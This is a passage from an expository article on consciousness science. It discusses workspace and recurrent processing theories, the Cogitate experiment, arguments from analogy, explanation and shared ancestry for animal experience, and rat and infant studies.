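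By the same reasoning, if people deny seeing an arrowhead and also cannot use it for any of the abilities associated with conscious perception, the simplest explanation is that they did not experience it. But someone who agrees with Phillips could say that they did experience it, only too weakly to support those abilities. McKilliam acknowledges a deeper difficulty that Phillips raised in 2018. Researchers may end up associating consciousness with information that is widely available in the brain if they begin by trusting reports, but with sensory processing if they begin by trusting accurate performance. Temperature was easier to study because everyone was converging on a single quantity. McKilliam suggests that researchers may agree about starting with reports more than they appear to, but calls this speculative.

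### Sharing information widely or processing it in local loops

Global workspace theory explains why so many abilities depend on conscious perception. The workspace shares information with systems such as those for memory and planning, and also sends it back to the sensory systems it came from. Someone who sees an arrowhead can therefore remember how it related to the last few targets and change her response. If the arrowhead stays outside the workspace, it has only local effects, such as preparing a movement to the left. Supporters of the theory think that in people the workspace depends on the cortex, especially the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead. They therefore expect that when a stimulus goes from unseen to seen, activity will spread suddenly to frontal areas, which will then carry information about what the person sees.

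Recurrent processing theory requires much less for experience. Signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the visual areas, from those that detect simple features to those that respond to whole objects. The theory holds that this forward sweep is unconscious, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the two keep influencing each other. A mask prevents the experience because the earlier areas are already processing the mask when the returning signals arrive. Supporters do not expect the prefrontal cortex to be necessary.

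Both theories can explain the usual masking results, since a mask could interrupt the loops and so also keep the information out of the workspace. They disagree about whether the person has an experience if the loops continue but the information doesn't reach the workspace. Supporters of recurrent processing would say that the person has an experience they cannot report, while workspace theorists would say that there is no experience yet, and the lack of a report is consistent with both views.

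Some experiments seem to produce this situation. Participants look briefly at a display of several items and say that they clearly saw all of them, but can recall only some. Block concludes that they experienced more than they could access. The psychologist Sid Kouider and his colleagues think the participants are mistaken about how much they saw. In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within a decade whether experience requires access. *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, which Phillips published in 2018, explains why this is so hard to settle. Researchers have to start with clear cases of conscious and unconscious perception, which they identify by what people report or deliberately do. But this behaviour is equally evidence of access and of experience, so in the clear cases access and experience are either both present or both absent.

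### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, organised the best-known attempt to test rival theories against each other. The experiment compared workspace theory with integrated information theory, in which consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system affect one another as a unified whole. Like recurrent processing theory, integrated information theory locates human visual experience mainly towards the back of the brain, but for different reasons. Supporters of the two theories being tested helped design the experiment and agreed on their predictions before anyone collected data.

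The consortium published its results in *Nature* in 2025. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 participants as they looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. Some participants lay in a scanner that measures blood flow, others sat under sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and the rest were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because the content of experience changes at both moments.

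Neither set of predictions fully succeeded. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, as integrated information theorists expected, but the sustained synchronisation between areas did not appear. Information about the type of picture reached the frontal cortex, as workspace theorists expected, but there was generally no second burst of activity when the picture disappeared. The researchers also found little trace in the prefrontal cortex of some features participants could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned.

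These results count against particular claims about how each mechanism works in people, but they are less informative about sufficiency. All the pictures were easy to see, so the experiment did not compare seeing with not seeing. It could show that activity one theory predicts during experience was missing, but it could not refute the claim that this activity is sufficient, because that would require finding the activity without experience.

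When the results were first released in 2023, supporters of both theories pointed to limitations in the data. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024), in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, reports that they reached opposite conclusions about the role of the prefrontal cortex. He expects similar difficulties with later tests of this kind, because scientists can reasonably revise a theory after a failed prediction and have not agreed how many failures should lead them to abandon it. Testing a revised theory could require another project lasting years and costing millions of dollars. Each project also compares only a few theories, so a clear win for one would not show that it was better than those left out.

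### Enough for experience, but where?

Even a conclusive experiment on people would leave some questions about sufficiency open, because "this mechanism produces the experience" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that M accompanies C, which in the songbird example means that people have a working workspace whenever they consciously hear. The contrastive method can support this claim directly. But forming a memory of a sound and preparing to report it also accompany conscious hearing, and they may be consequences of the experience rather than causes of it.

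A stronger claim is that M is enough for C in an otherwise normal human brain. To test this, researchers have to look for cases in which people have M without C, which would show that the claim is false. Birch thinks it plausible that a healthy human brain with an intact workspace is sufficient for the capacity for experience, and considers the evidence for this substantial.

That claim could be true even if workspace theory were wrong about what produces experience. If recurrent processing theory is right, visual experience comes from looped processing in the visual areas. In a normal human brain, a picture presumably reaches the workspace only after this processing, so everything visual in the workspace would be conscious because of the loops. An animal with a workspace but no such loops would have no visual experience.

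The strongest claim is that M is enough for C in any system. But M might be enough only when the rest of a normal human brain surrounds it. The argument about songbirds requires M to be enough in a songbird's brain, which differs from a human one, though not in every possible system. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* makes the related point that the assumptions which let researchers generalise from one group of people to another do not automatically extend to non-humans.

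Birch distinguishes a cautious reading of workspace theory from an ambitious one. On the cautious reading, the theory describes only what makes information conscious in healthy adult humans. On the ambitious reading, a workspace is evidence of experience wherever it occurs, so we need to define what counts as a workspace. The human one supplies information to many systems, including those for speech and for understanding other minds. An animal that lacks one of these systems might still have a workspace that is sufficient for experience, but this is harder to judge if it lacks most of them. Counting any system that spreads information around would include some very simple robots. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of a garden snail, whose nervous system spreads information widely enough to coordinate its actions, and asks whether that is sufficient.

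A theory with fewer requirements applies to more animals but has weaker evidence behind it. If researchers require the full human workspace, they can use reports from healthy adults as evidence, but no other animal qualifies. If they require much less, they need evidence that people with only that much are conscious, and such people usually cannot report anything. Birch calls this the dilemma of demandingness. It is especially severe for the hypothesis that the midbrain, which lies beneath the cortex, can support experience on its own.

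The same mechanism can also be described in more than one way. *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, another paper by McKilliam, points out that workspace theory can link consciousness either to a way of organising information or to the particular way human neurons carry it out. The two always occur together in people, so comparing seen and unseen stimuli cannot show which one consciousness depends on. *Pluralism within limits* discusses the possibility that several different mechanisms each produce experience. If so, workspace and recurrent processing theorists might both have found a sufficient mechanism, and would be wrong only to deny that the other mechanism could also be sufficient.

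### Unconscious states and non-conscious beings

The abilities that masking removes raise a similar problem. *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* (Browning and Veit, 2020) distinguishes unconscious processes, which happen outside awareness in a conscious being, from nonconscious processes, which happen in a being that has no experience. Almost every proposed indicator of consciousness comes from comparing conscious with unconscious processes in people, but researchers then use it for a different task, distinguishing conscious beings from nonconscious ones. Browning and Veit call this the indicator validity problem.

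Their analogy is with someone who tries to define life by comparing living animals with dead ones. Dead animals decompose and living ones do not, so she might take the absence of decomposition as a sign of life. This test works for the animals she studied but fails for things that were never alive. It would count a rock as alive, because rocks do not decompose either.

An indicator could mislead in this way because different brains may do the same task by different means. People might need experience for rapid reversal learning only because of how the human brain evolved or developed during childhood. Another animal might have a separate circuit that does the task without experience. Masking shows that unconscious processes in the human brain cannot do the task quickly, but it does not show whether an animal without experience could.

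It may also be a mistake to dismiss a behaviour as evidence of consciousness because people can perform it without awareness. People sometimes drive home and remember nothing of the journey, and some people who take certain sleeping pills have driven, shopped or cooked while apparently asleep. But a driver may be able to steer without awareness only because she once learned to drive consciously. If so, a being that had never been conscious could not have acquired the habit, and the behaviour would still be evidence of consciousness.

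Birch hopes to strengthen the evidence by looking for a cluster of abilities that appear and disappear together depending on whether a stimulus is masked. A cluster is harder to explain away than a single ability, because a sceptic who proposes a separate unconscious mechanism for each ability must also explain why the same mask disables them all. Browning and Veit's objection still applies, since every ability in the cluster was chosen by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people. If this comparison is a poor guide to which beings are conscious, adding more abilities chosen in the same way will not solve the problem. Browning and Veit recommend combining indicators that rest on independent assumptions.

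## What allows a finding about people to be applied to other beings?

A finding about one population can fail to hold in another. The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Program reduced malnutrition in Indian communities by supplying food and teaching mothers about nutrition. The same approach did not succeed in Bangladesh, where families had a different division of responsibility for feeding children. Other findings apply everywhere. The law of gravitation, for example, applies to both apples and distant planets.

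If a theory of consciousness were universal, like the law of gravitation, researchers could apply it to songbirds without further argument. Integrated information theory is meant to be universal, but its supporters arrived at its basic principles by reflecting on human experience, so it may hold only for beings like us. Many explanations in biology are local, such as an account of how people digest food, which does not hold for cows. Negro and Mudrik leave open whether consciousness has a universal or a local explanation, and ask what could justify applying a human finding to other beings even if the explanation is local.

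The philosopher of science Daniel Steel describes two problems with extrapolating from one population to another. The first, the extrapolator's circle, is that it is hard to learn something new about the target population without assuming it at the start. The second, the problem of difference, is that it is hard to decide which of the many differences between the source population and the target matter. Philosophers have mostly relied on two arguments for experience in others, one from analogy and one from explanation.

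### The argument from analogy

Augustine used a version of this argument, and Hyslop and Jackson defended it in 1972. Applied to songbirds, it runs as follows.

1. In healthy adults, certain behaviour and brain activity reliably accompany conscious hearing.
2. Songbirds show certain behaviour and brain activity in response to sounds.
3. What songbirds show is similar to what people show.
4. So songbirds probably hear consciously.

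An old objection is that each of us directly knows only one case of consciousness, our own, and one case is a poor basis for a general conclusion. Starting from healthy adults gives a much larger sample, but only if we already know that other people are conscious. In a survey of the debate about animals, the philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson asks why we should need an analogy for animals if we did not need one for people.

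Another objection, from Gilbert Ryle and Robert Pargetter, is that nobody can check the conclusion. Someone who infers that the swans on the next lake are white can go and look. Hyslop and Jackson replied that being able to check an inference doesn't make it stronger, because the check could also show that it is wrong. That seems right about any single inference, but people learn from past checks which similarities to rely on. Mckilliam points out that we can support conclusions about the chillies on a bush by appealing to earlier successful inferences about chillies. Nobody has a comparable record of checked inferences about experience in animals.

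### The argument from explanation

Pargetter argued in 1984 that we should accept other minds because they explain what we observe, which is also why scientists accept genes and electrons. By this argument, which leaves out the mechanism, songbirds probably hear consciously, because that would explain their response to sounds better than any other hypothesis.

The philosopher Michael Tye describes finding a cyclist on the road beside a bent bicycle, groaning, with blood running down his arm. The cyclist asks for aspirin. Tye thinks we are justified in believing that the man is in pain, because pain best explains his behaviour.

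This argument does not start from a single case or require the other being to resemble us. A creature with no face and an unfamiliar body could still behave in ways that pain would explain. The argument from analogy would provide little reason to attribute experience to such a creature, so relying on it might lead us to miss experience where it exists.

### Circularity and difference

According to Negro and Mudrik, the argument from explanation falls into the extrapolator's circle when it uses conscious hearing to explain the birds' response. Suppose a theory tested on people implies that nobody can notice a changed pattern of sounds without consciously hearing the sounds. Conscious hearing is then a good explanation when a person notices the change. But songbirds might notice it through unconscious processing, and using the theory to dismiss that possibility already assumes that the theory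 applies to songbirds.

Scientists often apply theories to new cases without first proving that they hold there. Adams and Leverrier did this when they applied Newton's theory to the orbit of Uranus, but astronomers had already tested that theory on many different bodies. Researchers have tested theories of consciousness almost entirely on humans, so they have much less reason to expect those theories to hold for other species.

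The problem of difference threatens this argument less because the argument does not rest on resemblance. Its defenders can say that a difference between birds and people matters only if the best explanation of human experience makes it relevant. They would then need an explanation good enough to identify the relevant features, and Negro and Mudrik doubt that any current theory can do this.

The argument from analogy can avoid the circle because it infers the songbirds' experience from their similarity to people, without assuming that the human explanation already applies to them. But songbirds also differ from people in many ways, and its premises set no limit on how different they can be before the inference fails. This is a serious practical problem even between mammals, since cancer research on animals has been of limited use in predicting what will work in people.

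### When one case is enough

Some conclusions drawn from a single case are sensible. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, observes that a person who has a navel can reasonably conclude that other people have one, but owning a purple bow tie gives him no reason to think that they own one too. Hyslop and Jackson's answer to the problem of difference depends on the distinction between these cases. They hold that we can project a property from one thing to another when both belong to a natural kind, a group that reflects how the world is rather than how people choose to sort it. A hen's egg breaks when dropped because of what its shell is made of. Other eggs have similar shells, so we can expect a seagull's egg to break too, even if we have never dropped one.

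Mckilliam explains such inferences by what he calls a similarity-generating mechanism. Someone who bites into one chilli and finds it hot infers that the others on the bush are hot too. Their heat depends on how much capsaicin they contain, and chillies grown on the same plant in the same conditions contain similar amounts. The inference would lose its support if someone had grafted a different strain onto half the bush.

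For consciousness, the corresponding mechanism would be the kind of processing that Mckilliam thinks underlies both experience and the abilities that masking removes. If songbirds share it, researchers can infer from the human case that the birds have experience too, much as they would infer from one hot chilli that the next will be hot. To justify this inference, they have to show that the link between the abilities and experience in people is neither a coincidence nor peculiar to humans. The best way to show this would be to identify the mechanism, but researchers have not yet done so.

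The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine doubts that consciousness is a single kind. She argues that the word covers a group of capacities, and that a being could have some without the others. Similarly, "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a chemical test on a piece of jadeite is no guide to nephrite. If consciousness is like jade, showing that a crow has one of the capacities would not show that it has the others. Most researchers assume that consciousness is a single kind, as their search for a single neural basis suggests, but their assumption is not evidence against Irvine's view.

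Irvine's objection might still allow narrower conclusions. Even if nothing unites pain, vision and hearing, each might depend on a mechanism that people share with some animals. Researchers could then apply a finding about pain in people to rats without claiming to have a general test for consciousness. They would have to make a separate case for each capacity, and success with one would provide little support for the next.

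### The argument from shared ancestry

Evolution gives a more specific reason to expect similarity. Biologists reconstructing family trees usually prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. For example, sparrows and robins have wings and crocodiles do not. If the common ancestor of all three had no wings, a tree on which sparrows and robins are each other's closest relatives requires only one change, the evolution of wings. A tree that pairs robins with crocodiles requires at least two changes.

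Sober applies this reasoning to minds. Suppose that people and another species both produce some behaviour, and that in people a mental state M produces it. A different internal state, A, could produce the same behaviour. Suppose also that their distant ancestors had neither the behaviour nor either state. If both species have M, one change is enough to explain the behaviour, because M could have evolved once and been inherited by both. If people have M and the other species has A, at least two changes must have occurred. The hypothesis that the other species shares our mental state is therefore simpler.

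In Sober's view, simplicity matters here because it reflects probability. Suppose, for example, that the most recent common ancestor of people and some animal was equally likely to have M or A, and that each line of descent had a 0.9 chance of ending up with the ancestor's state. People and the animal match if both lines kept that state (0.81) or both switched (0.01). The probability that people have M is therefore 0.82 if the animal has M and 0.18 if the animal has A, so finding M in people favours M over A in the animal by about four and a half to one.

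If the lines separated so long ago that the chance of keeping the ancestor's state was only 0.6, the two probabilities become 0.52 and 0.48, and we can infer almost nothing about the animal from our own case. This fits the primatologist Frans de Waal's suggestion that the argument is strongest for our close relatives. Sober's general result assumes only that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, that no outcome is certain, and that the lines evolve independently after they split. He does not claim to know how large the effect is in any real case.

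Sober's analysis also answers the complaint about generalising from a single case. Suppose we draw coloured balls from one urn to learn about the contents of another. We learn something from even one ball if someone filled both urns from the same barrel, but nothing from a thousand if the contents are unconnected. Common ancestry connects people with other animals, so a sceptic who says that our own case is no guide to theirs is making a factual claim that needs support. Sober thinks that extrapolating from our own case is probably unjustified for computers and for life that evolved on another planet, which share no ancestry with us, and that we would have to judge such beings by their behaviour alone.

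Even among animals, the argument applies only when both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. Some ants take slaves, but they did not inherit the practice from an ancestor they share with human slave owners, so simplicity gives no reason to look for the same psychology in both. Similarly, if birds and mammals separately evolved the ability to notice changed patterns of sound, two evolutionary changes were needed whichever mechanism songbirds use.

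Known differences between brains can also remove the advantage. Suppose the behaviour depends on one kind of neural state in people and a different kind in the other species, and their distant ancestors had neither. At least two neural changes must then have evolved, whether or not both states amount to M, so counting changes no longer favours either hypothesis.

Sober's reasoning is mainly about which mental state lies behind a behaviour. Negro and Mudrik consider extending it to whether that state is experienced. If features that accompany consciousness in people also accompany it in songbirds, evolution had to link the two only once. If the same features are unconscious in songbirds, evolution had to produce two versions of them. A sceptic who thinks these features became conscious only in brains with a large cortex can reply, in line with Sober's second limit, that the cortex had to grow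 in our ancestors anyway, so the theory requires no additional change.

### Combining analogy with explanation

The argument from shared ancestry starts from a similarity and ends by comparing explanations. Negro and Mudrik propose that good inferences about experience generally combine these two steps, and call the combination analogical abduction. They take the term from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who uses it for explaining a phenomenon by proposing something partly new, modelled on something familiar. Here, the partly new thing is experience in another kind of being, modelled on human experience.

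The following table sets out their argument and applies it to the imaginary songbirds.

| Step | General form | Songbirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are data about observable features of the source population. | People notice when the overall pattern in a series of sounds changes. |
| 2 | There are data about observable features of the target population. | Songbirds respond when the overall pattern changes. |
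| 3 | The two sets of data are similar in relevant ways. | Both respond to the pattern as a whole and not only to an unusual sound. |
| 4 | Good models explain how such features are connected with experience in the source. | According to workspace theory, people can do this only with sounds they consciously hear. |
| 5 | If the target had experience, its features would be connected with experience in the same way. | If songbirds hear consciously, the human explanation extends to their behaviour. |
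| 6 | This hypothesis is better than any other. | It is better than, for example, the hypothesis that songbirds keep an unconscious tally of recent sounds. |
| Conclusion | The target probably has experience. | Songbirds probably hear consciously. |

The first three steps come from the argument from analogy and the others from the argument from explanation. Negro and Mudrik think this escapes the circle, because the similarity between birds and people gives researchers a reason to propose, rather than assume, that the human explanation extends to birds. But a reason to propose a hypothesis is much weaker than a reason to believe it, and most of what remains to be shown is in step 6. Someone who thinks that songbirds use a tally can accept every step before it. For now, Negro and Mudrik regard such arguments as weak abductions.

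One proposal for dealing with the differences between people and other beings is to compare their structure. Two systems have the same structure if each relevant part of one corresponds to a part of the other, and the parts affect one another in corresponding ways. A doorbell with a hammer and an electronic one with a loudspeaker share the sequence of press, signal and sound, although they have few components in common. If researchers had a convincing model of how experience depends on structure in people, they could ignore every difference between people and birds that isn't structural.

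Real systems match humans only to some degree, and nobody has established how close the match must be for a finding about people to apply to them. Some philosophers would rely on a cluster of similarities, but it is unclear how many would be enough. Negro and Mudrik expect more difficulty with artificial systems, partly because these systems share no ancestry with us and because designers may have built in the relevant features on purpose.

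### Evidence that experience explains, and evidence that explains experience

The connection in step 4 depends on the kind of evidence. When the evidence is behaviour, Negro and Mudrik treat it as evidence of experience because they take experience to be its cause. On workspace theory as they describe it, being conscious is the same thing, for information, as being accessible in the workspace, and this accessibility allows a person to keep the sounds together long enough to notice the pattern.

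With evidence about mechanisms, we have to reason from the best explanation to what it explains, rather than the other way round. A bird's conscious hearing would not explain why its brain has feedback loops. But if such loops best explain conscious hearing, we can infer the hearing from the loops, just as Lipton's driver infers from the cold that the car will not start.

Lipton thought the explanation in such an inference should be causal. Negro and Mudrik drop this requirement because, on recurrent processing theory, the experience consists in the loops rather than being caused by them. They also point out that each kind of evidence requires its own background knowledge. Arguing from behaviour requires knowing what experience enables people to do, and arguing from mechanisms requires knowing what experience depends on in the brain, but researchers know neither very well.

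The driver in Lipton's example can reasonably predict that the car won't start only if this sort of car usually fails in this sort of cold. Cold would explain the failure, but many cars start on cold mornings, and a driver familiar only with old petrol cars might be quite wrong about a new electric one. Similarly, feedback loops might be the best explanation of conscious hearing in a songbird that had it, even if most animals with such loops had no experience at all. Inferring from a songbird's feedback loops that it hears consciously therefore requires a sufficiency claim that holds for songbirds.

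### Does experience explain behaviour at all?

Mckilliam disagrees with the view that we infer experience from behaviour because experience explains it. He distinguishes two ways explanation can support a conclusion. When someone infers rain from a wet street, the rain explains why the street is wet. Someone who disliked a novel can also infer that she would dislike another copy with the same title and author, although the contents of the second copy explain nothing she has observed. She projects those contents from the first copy because she knows that publishers copy the same text, which explains why books that share a title and author usually share a plot.

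Mckilliam thinks that Tye switches between these two uses without saying so. Tye distinguishes how pain feels from its causal role, which is to result from injury and lead to reactions such as groaning. In some passages he uses the feeling to explain what pain does, writing for instance that our experiences function as they do "precisely because of how they feel". But he also considers someone who believes that other people have only "ersatz pain", a state with the causal role of pain but no feeling. Tye answers that real pain better explains the facts. Ersatz pain would produce the same groans, so the feeling can't explain them here. Mckilliam concludes that in this passage Tye is projecting the feeling from his own case.

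To support his own view, Mckilliam imagines an intelligent being with no experience that studies human behaviour. It might conclude that people have beliefs, desires and plans. But he assumes, as many philosophers do, that these states, described from the outside, are enough to explain everything people do, so the investigator would have no reason to add that some of them feel like something. We have a reason only because we know from our own case that they do. He allows that the investigator might have to posit experience to explain why people find consciousness puzzling and talk about it, but crows and bees do not offer this kind of evidence.

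James argued that feelings must affect behaviour for evolution to have shaped them, so a follower of his would reject the assumption about complete explanations. But Mckilliam does not deny that feelings have effects. If experiences are brain states, they have whatever effects those brain states have, and the imaginary investigator has been studying experiences all along without realising it. Mckilliam's point is that the cyclist's groans are direct evidence only that he is in the psychological state that makes people groan, and that we use projection to reach the further conclusion that he feels something.

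In the argument from mechanisms, even the best behavioural experiments therefore support only the presence claim, that the being has a workspace. Researchers must still infer that experience accompanies the workspace, as it does in people. Negro and Mudrik's account of behavioural evidence makes this gap look smaller because it relies on a theory that identifies the workspace with consciousness. Anyone who doubts that the two are identical still has to answer Mckilliam's question.

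### Treating animals as experimental models

The philosopher of science Tudor Baetu proposes to avoid these disputes about theories by treating animal consciousness as an ordinary problem of extrapolation, the kind biologists face whenever they use one species as an experimental model for another. Biologists assess similarities and differences, and check whether results from one model partly recur in models with different strengths. They also look at which explanations, technologies and medical treatments based on several models together have succeeded or failed. None of this commits them to a theory of consciousness, and Baetu thinks such commitments have led researchers to reinterpret findings to suit their theories.

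An advantage of the proposal is that its conclusions can turn out to be wrong in practice. In drug research, scientists usually extrapolate from animals to people, and people can report the results. If drugs that make injured rats move normally again also relieve the pain that patients report, that is some evidence that the same mechanism is at work in both species. If the drugs repeatedly change the rats' behaviour but leave patients in pain, that behaviour was probably a poor measure of pain.

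Successes with rat models of pain are harder to interpret when the question is whether the rats feel anything. A drug that stops damaged nerves from sending signals would work in both rats and people, even if the rats had only a state that resembles pain but isn't felt. If the value of these models depends on the animals being conscious, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, their long use shows that many scientists have assumed that rats feel pain. But a useful model of nerve signals does not prove that they do. The method can still show how much of the human pain mechanism a rat has. Concluding from this that the rat feels pain requires a view about which parts of the mechanism matter, and Baetu's opponents will want a theory to support that view.

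### Block's harder problem

Even if we knew everything about the human brain, we might not know what allows a finding about people to be applied to other beings. The "hard problem" of consciousness is to explain why a given kind of brain activity goes with one experience rather than another, or with none. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) adds a problem about knowledge. He argues that two beliefs he shares with many other philosophers do not fit comfortably together. The first is that experience is real and we cannot define it in terms of what it does. The second, which they hold unless shown otherwise, is that experience has a scientific nature.

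Block's example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. He asks readers to suppose that Data is a "merely superficial functional isomorph of us", as Pautz and Stoljar quote him in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*. Data's internal states are related to one another, to what happens to him and to what he does in the ways that common sense takes ours to be. If someone steps on his foot, he goes into a state that makes him cry out and want it to end. But the physical basis of that state is entirely different from ours, because his brain is made of silicon chips.

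In people, the role that pain plays always occurs with the same biology, so human evidence cannot show whether the role or the biology is sufficient for pain. Block's discussion of roles suggests a comparison with sleeping pills. Suppose that every sleeping pill ever studied was an addictive barbiturate. The studies could not show whether the addiction came from the pills' effect on sleep or from the barbiturate. Researchers could find out by giving people a sleeping pill with a different ingredient. Data is like that pill because he has the role without the biology, but testing him does not help. He will say that his foot hurts whether or not it does, since saying so is part of the role. Block thinks that we cannot even conceive of what would give us good grounds for an answer.

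Philosophers who define experience by its role will say that Data is in pain and that there is nothing further to find out. Those who reject this definition also face a less extreme version of the problem with animals. A songbird's brain may have something that plays the workspace's role, and it shares much of our biology, since it consists of living cells that send signals in much the same way as ours. But the cells are arranged differently, and we don't know whether the differences matter. Allen-Hermanson remarks that if Block is right, studying animal consciousness with any confidence requires examining how animals' brains resemble and differ from ours.

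Mckilliam suggests asking what best explains why a certain set of abilities comes and goes with experience in people. If a description of how the mind handles information explains this fully, we have reason to think that this organisation is what matters for experience. If the explanation works only when it includes details about neurons, those details probably matter too. Philosophers have often tested views about what matters by asking whether imaginary aliens or robots seem conscious, but their intuitions conflict. Mckilliam also sees little reason to trust these intuitions, because they have never been corrected through practice, as a chess champion's sense of a good move has been over thousands of games.

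Scientists could investigate this question, but Mckilliam expects complications, because a more detailed model may account for more of the abilities than a simpler one. Block could also object that explaining why the abilities occur together explains only what people can do. Experience might still depend on some biological detail that doesn't affect those abilities, and studying the abilities would never reveal it. Anyone who makes this objection should say which detail it might be and why it would matter, but Block holds that even then human evidence would not settle the question.

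## What would confirm that a population has the mechanism?

Researchers who accept that a mechanism is sufficient for an experience still have to show that rats, infants or crows have the mechanism. They usually start with a signature, something that accompanies the mechanism in people and that they can look for in beings that cannot report. As in the songbird example, a signature is good evidence of the mechanism only if the most plausible rival mechanisms would be unlikely to produce it. Four well-known experiments have used very different signatures: the effect of brain damage, a brain wave, the firing of single neurons and a pattern of wrong choices.

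### Rats and the unpleasantness of pain

People who take morphine sometimes say that they still feel pain but no longer mind it as much. Surgeons have produced a similar effect by damaging the anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, on the inner surface of each half. Patients can still say where the pain is, but it distresses them less. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) cites a series of operations that brought significant relief to 22 of 35 patients with pain from terminal cancer and 48 of 77 with other kinds of pain.

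Pain can also be unpleasant without having a clear location or intensity. *Minding Mammals* (Shriver, 2006) describes a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex, which registers where and how strongly something affects the body. A painful stimulus gave this patient a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between the fingertips and the shoulder, but the patient could not describe it further or say how strong the stimulus was. In healthy people, hypnosis can partly separate the unpleasantness of pain from its intensity. Pierre Rainville and his colleagues had hypnotized volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water and suggested that it was becoming more unpleasant. The volunteers then rated the pain as more unpleasant but no more intense. Brain scans showed that activity in the anterior cingulate rose and fell with the unpleasantness, while activity in part of the somatosensory cortex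 followed the intensity.

If rats have a similar mechanism, damage to the anterior cingulate should make them less inclined to avoid a painful touch without making them less sensitive to it. LaGraize, Fuchs and colleagues tested this in 2004. They tied off a spinal nerve in each rat, which made one hind paw abnormally sensitive, and put the rat in a box with a dark half and a light half. Rats normally prefer the dark, but the experimenter pressed the sensitive paw whenever the rat was in the dark half and the normal paw whenever it was in the light half. The injured rats spent 60 to 65% of their time in the light. After the experimenters destroyed the anterior cingulate, this fell to about 30%, about the same as in uninjured rats. The rats still pulled the sensitive paw away from a touch as readily as before.

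Pulling a paw away is not much evidence of pain by itself. Shriver points out that the nerves in a person's legs still respond to injury after the spinal cord has been cut, although the person says it doesn't hurt, and that even headless cockroaches can learn to hold their legs clear of an electrified liquid. He thinks earlier defenders of animal pain made their case too easy to dismiss by listing similarities between animals and people, such as shared pain-relieving receptors and nerve pathways, without saying why they matter. An animal could have all these similarities and still detect injuries without minding them. The human cases suggest that the similarity to look for is the anterior cingulate. All mammals have one, and in rats it seems to have much the same function as in people. Shriver concludes that it is reasonable to believe, though not certain, that other mammals experience pain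 in a way that matters morally.

The damage may instead have affected the rats' ability to learn, since a rat avoids the dark half only after learning that the experimenter presses its sensitive paw there. Fuchs and colleagues reply that rats with this kind of damage learn to distinguish visual patterns normally and, when hungry, press a bar even more often than undamaged rats. They also found that damage to the somatosensory cortex interfered with the paw's heightened sensitivity but did not stop the rats from avoiding the dark half. This resembles the patient who felt something unpleasant but could not describe it. General harm to learning would not explain why damage to one area affects avoidance and damage to the other affects sensitivity.

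Experiments with electric shocks are more of a problem. Formalin is an irritant that causes lasting pain when injected into a paw. In one experiment reported in *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture*, rats with an intact anterior cingulate cut the time they spent in a compartment associated with formalin from 305 to 184 seconds, while rats with damage there did not avoid it at all. But in another laboratory, similar damage did not stop rats from avoiding a place where they had received shocks. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* cites an earlier experiment suggesting that the area matters for lasting pain but not for brief pain. If that is right, the rat experiments support a narrower conclusion than Shriver's. (He describes the stimulus in the light-and-dark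 box as a shock, but the experimenters themselves describe it as mechanical.)

The rats' avoidance may also have nothing to do with feeling. In 2004 Johansen and Fields injected a stimulating chemical into the anterior cingulate of rats, which made them avoid a place where nothing had hurt them. They concluded that the area produces an "aversive teaching signal". Such a signal might change an animal's behaviour without feeling like anything, since even spinal cords detached from the brain can learn simple avoidance. Shriver suggests that more complex learning may require experience. But the lesion experiments can't test this, because a lesion would have the same effect on where the rat spends its time whether it destroyed a felt unpleasantness or an unfelt teaching signal.

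The operations show that the anterior cingulate contributes to the unpleasantness of pain in an otherwise working human brain, but not that it is enough to produce it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that a state is conscious only if the being is disposed to have a thought about that state, which rats may be unable to do. He could therefore accept every result from the rat experiments without concluding that the rats' pain is conscious. Shriver answers that Carruthers has not made clear what research could support or refute his theory. That is a good reason for scientists to work on other theories, but it does not show that Carruthers is wrong.

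### Infants and the late response to faces

Until the 1980s, many doctors believed newborns reacted to injury only by reflex, and surgeons operated on them without anaesthesia. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, later evidence from behaviour and brain activity has convinced many experts that newborns do feel pain. Infants have the same brain areas as adults, though immature, so the dispute is mainly about when those areas begin to work in the way that matters for experience.

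As an experimenter shows adults a masked picture for longer, some early brain responses grow gradually, but a later one increases sharply at about the point where people begin to report seeing the picture. Workspace theorists take this late response as a sign that the information has reached the workspace. *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants* (Kouider, Stahlhut and colleagues, 2013) tested for it in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the infants' scalps while showing them masked faces at various levels of visibility.

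All three age groups had a late response that increased sharply at about the point where the researchers expected the faces to become visible. In the five-month-olds, it was weak and started about 900 milliseconds after the face appeared, compared with about 750 in the older infants. Kouider told Science News (*Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies' brains*) that his team had not expected to find it in infants that young.

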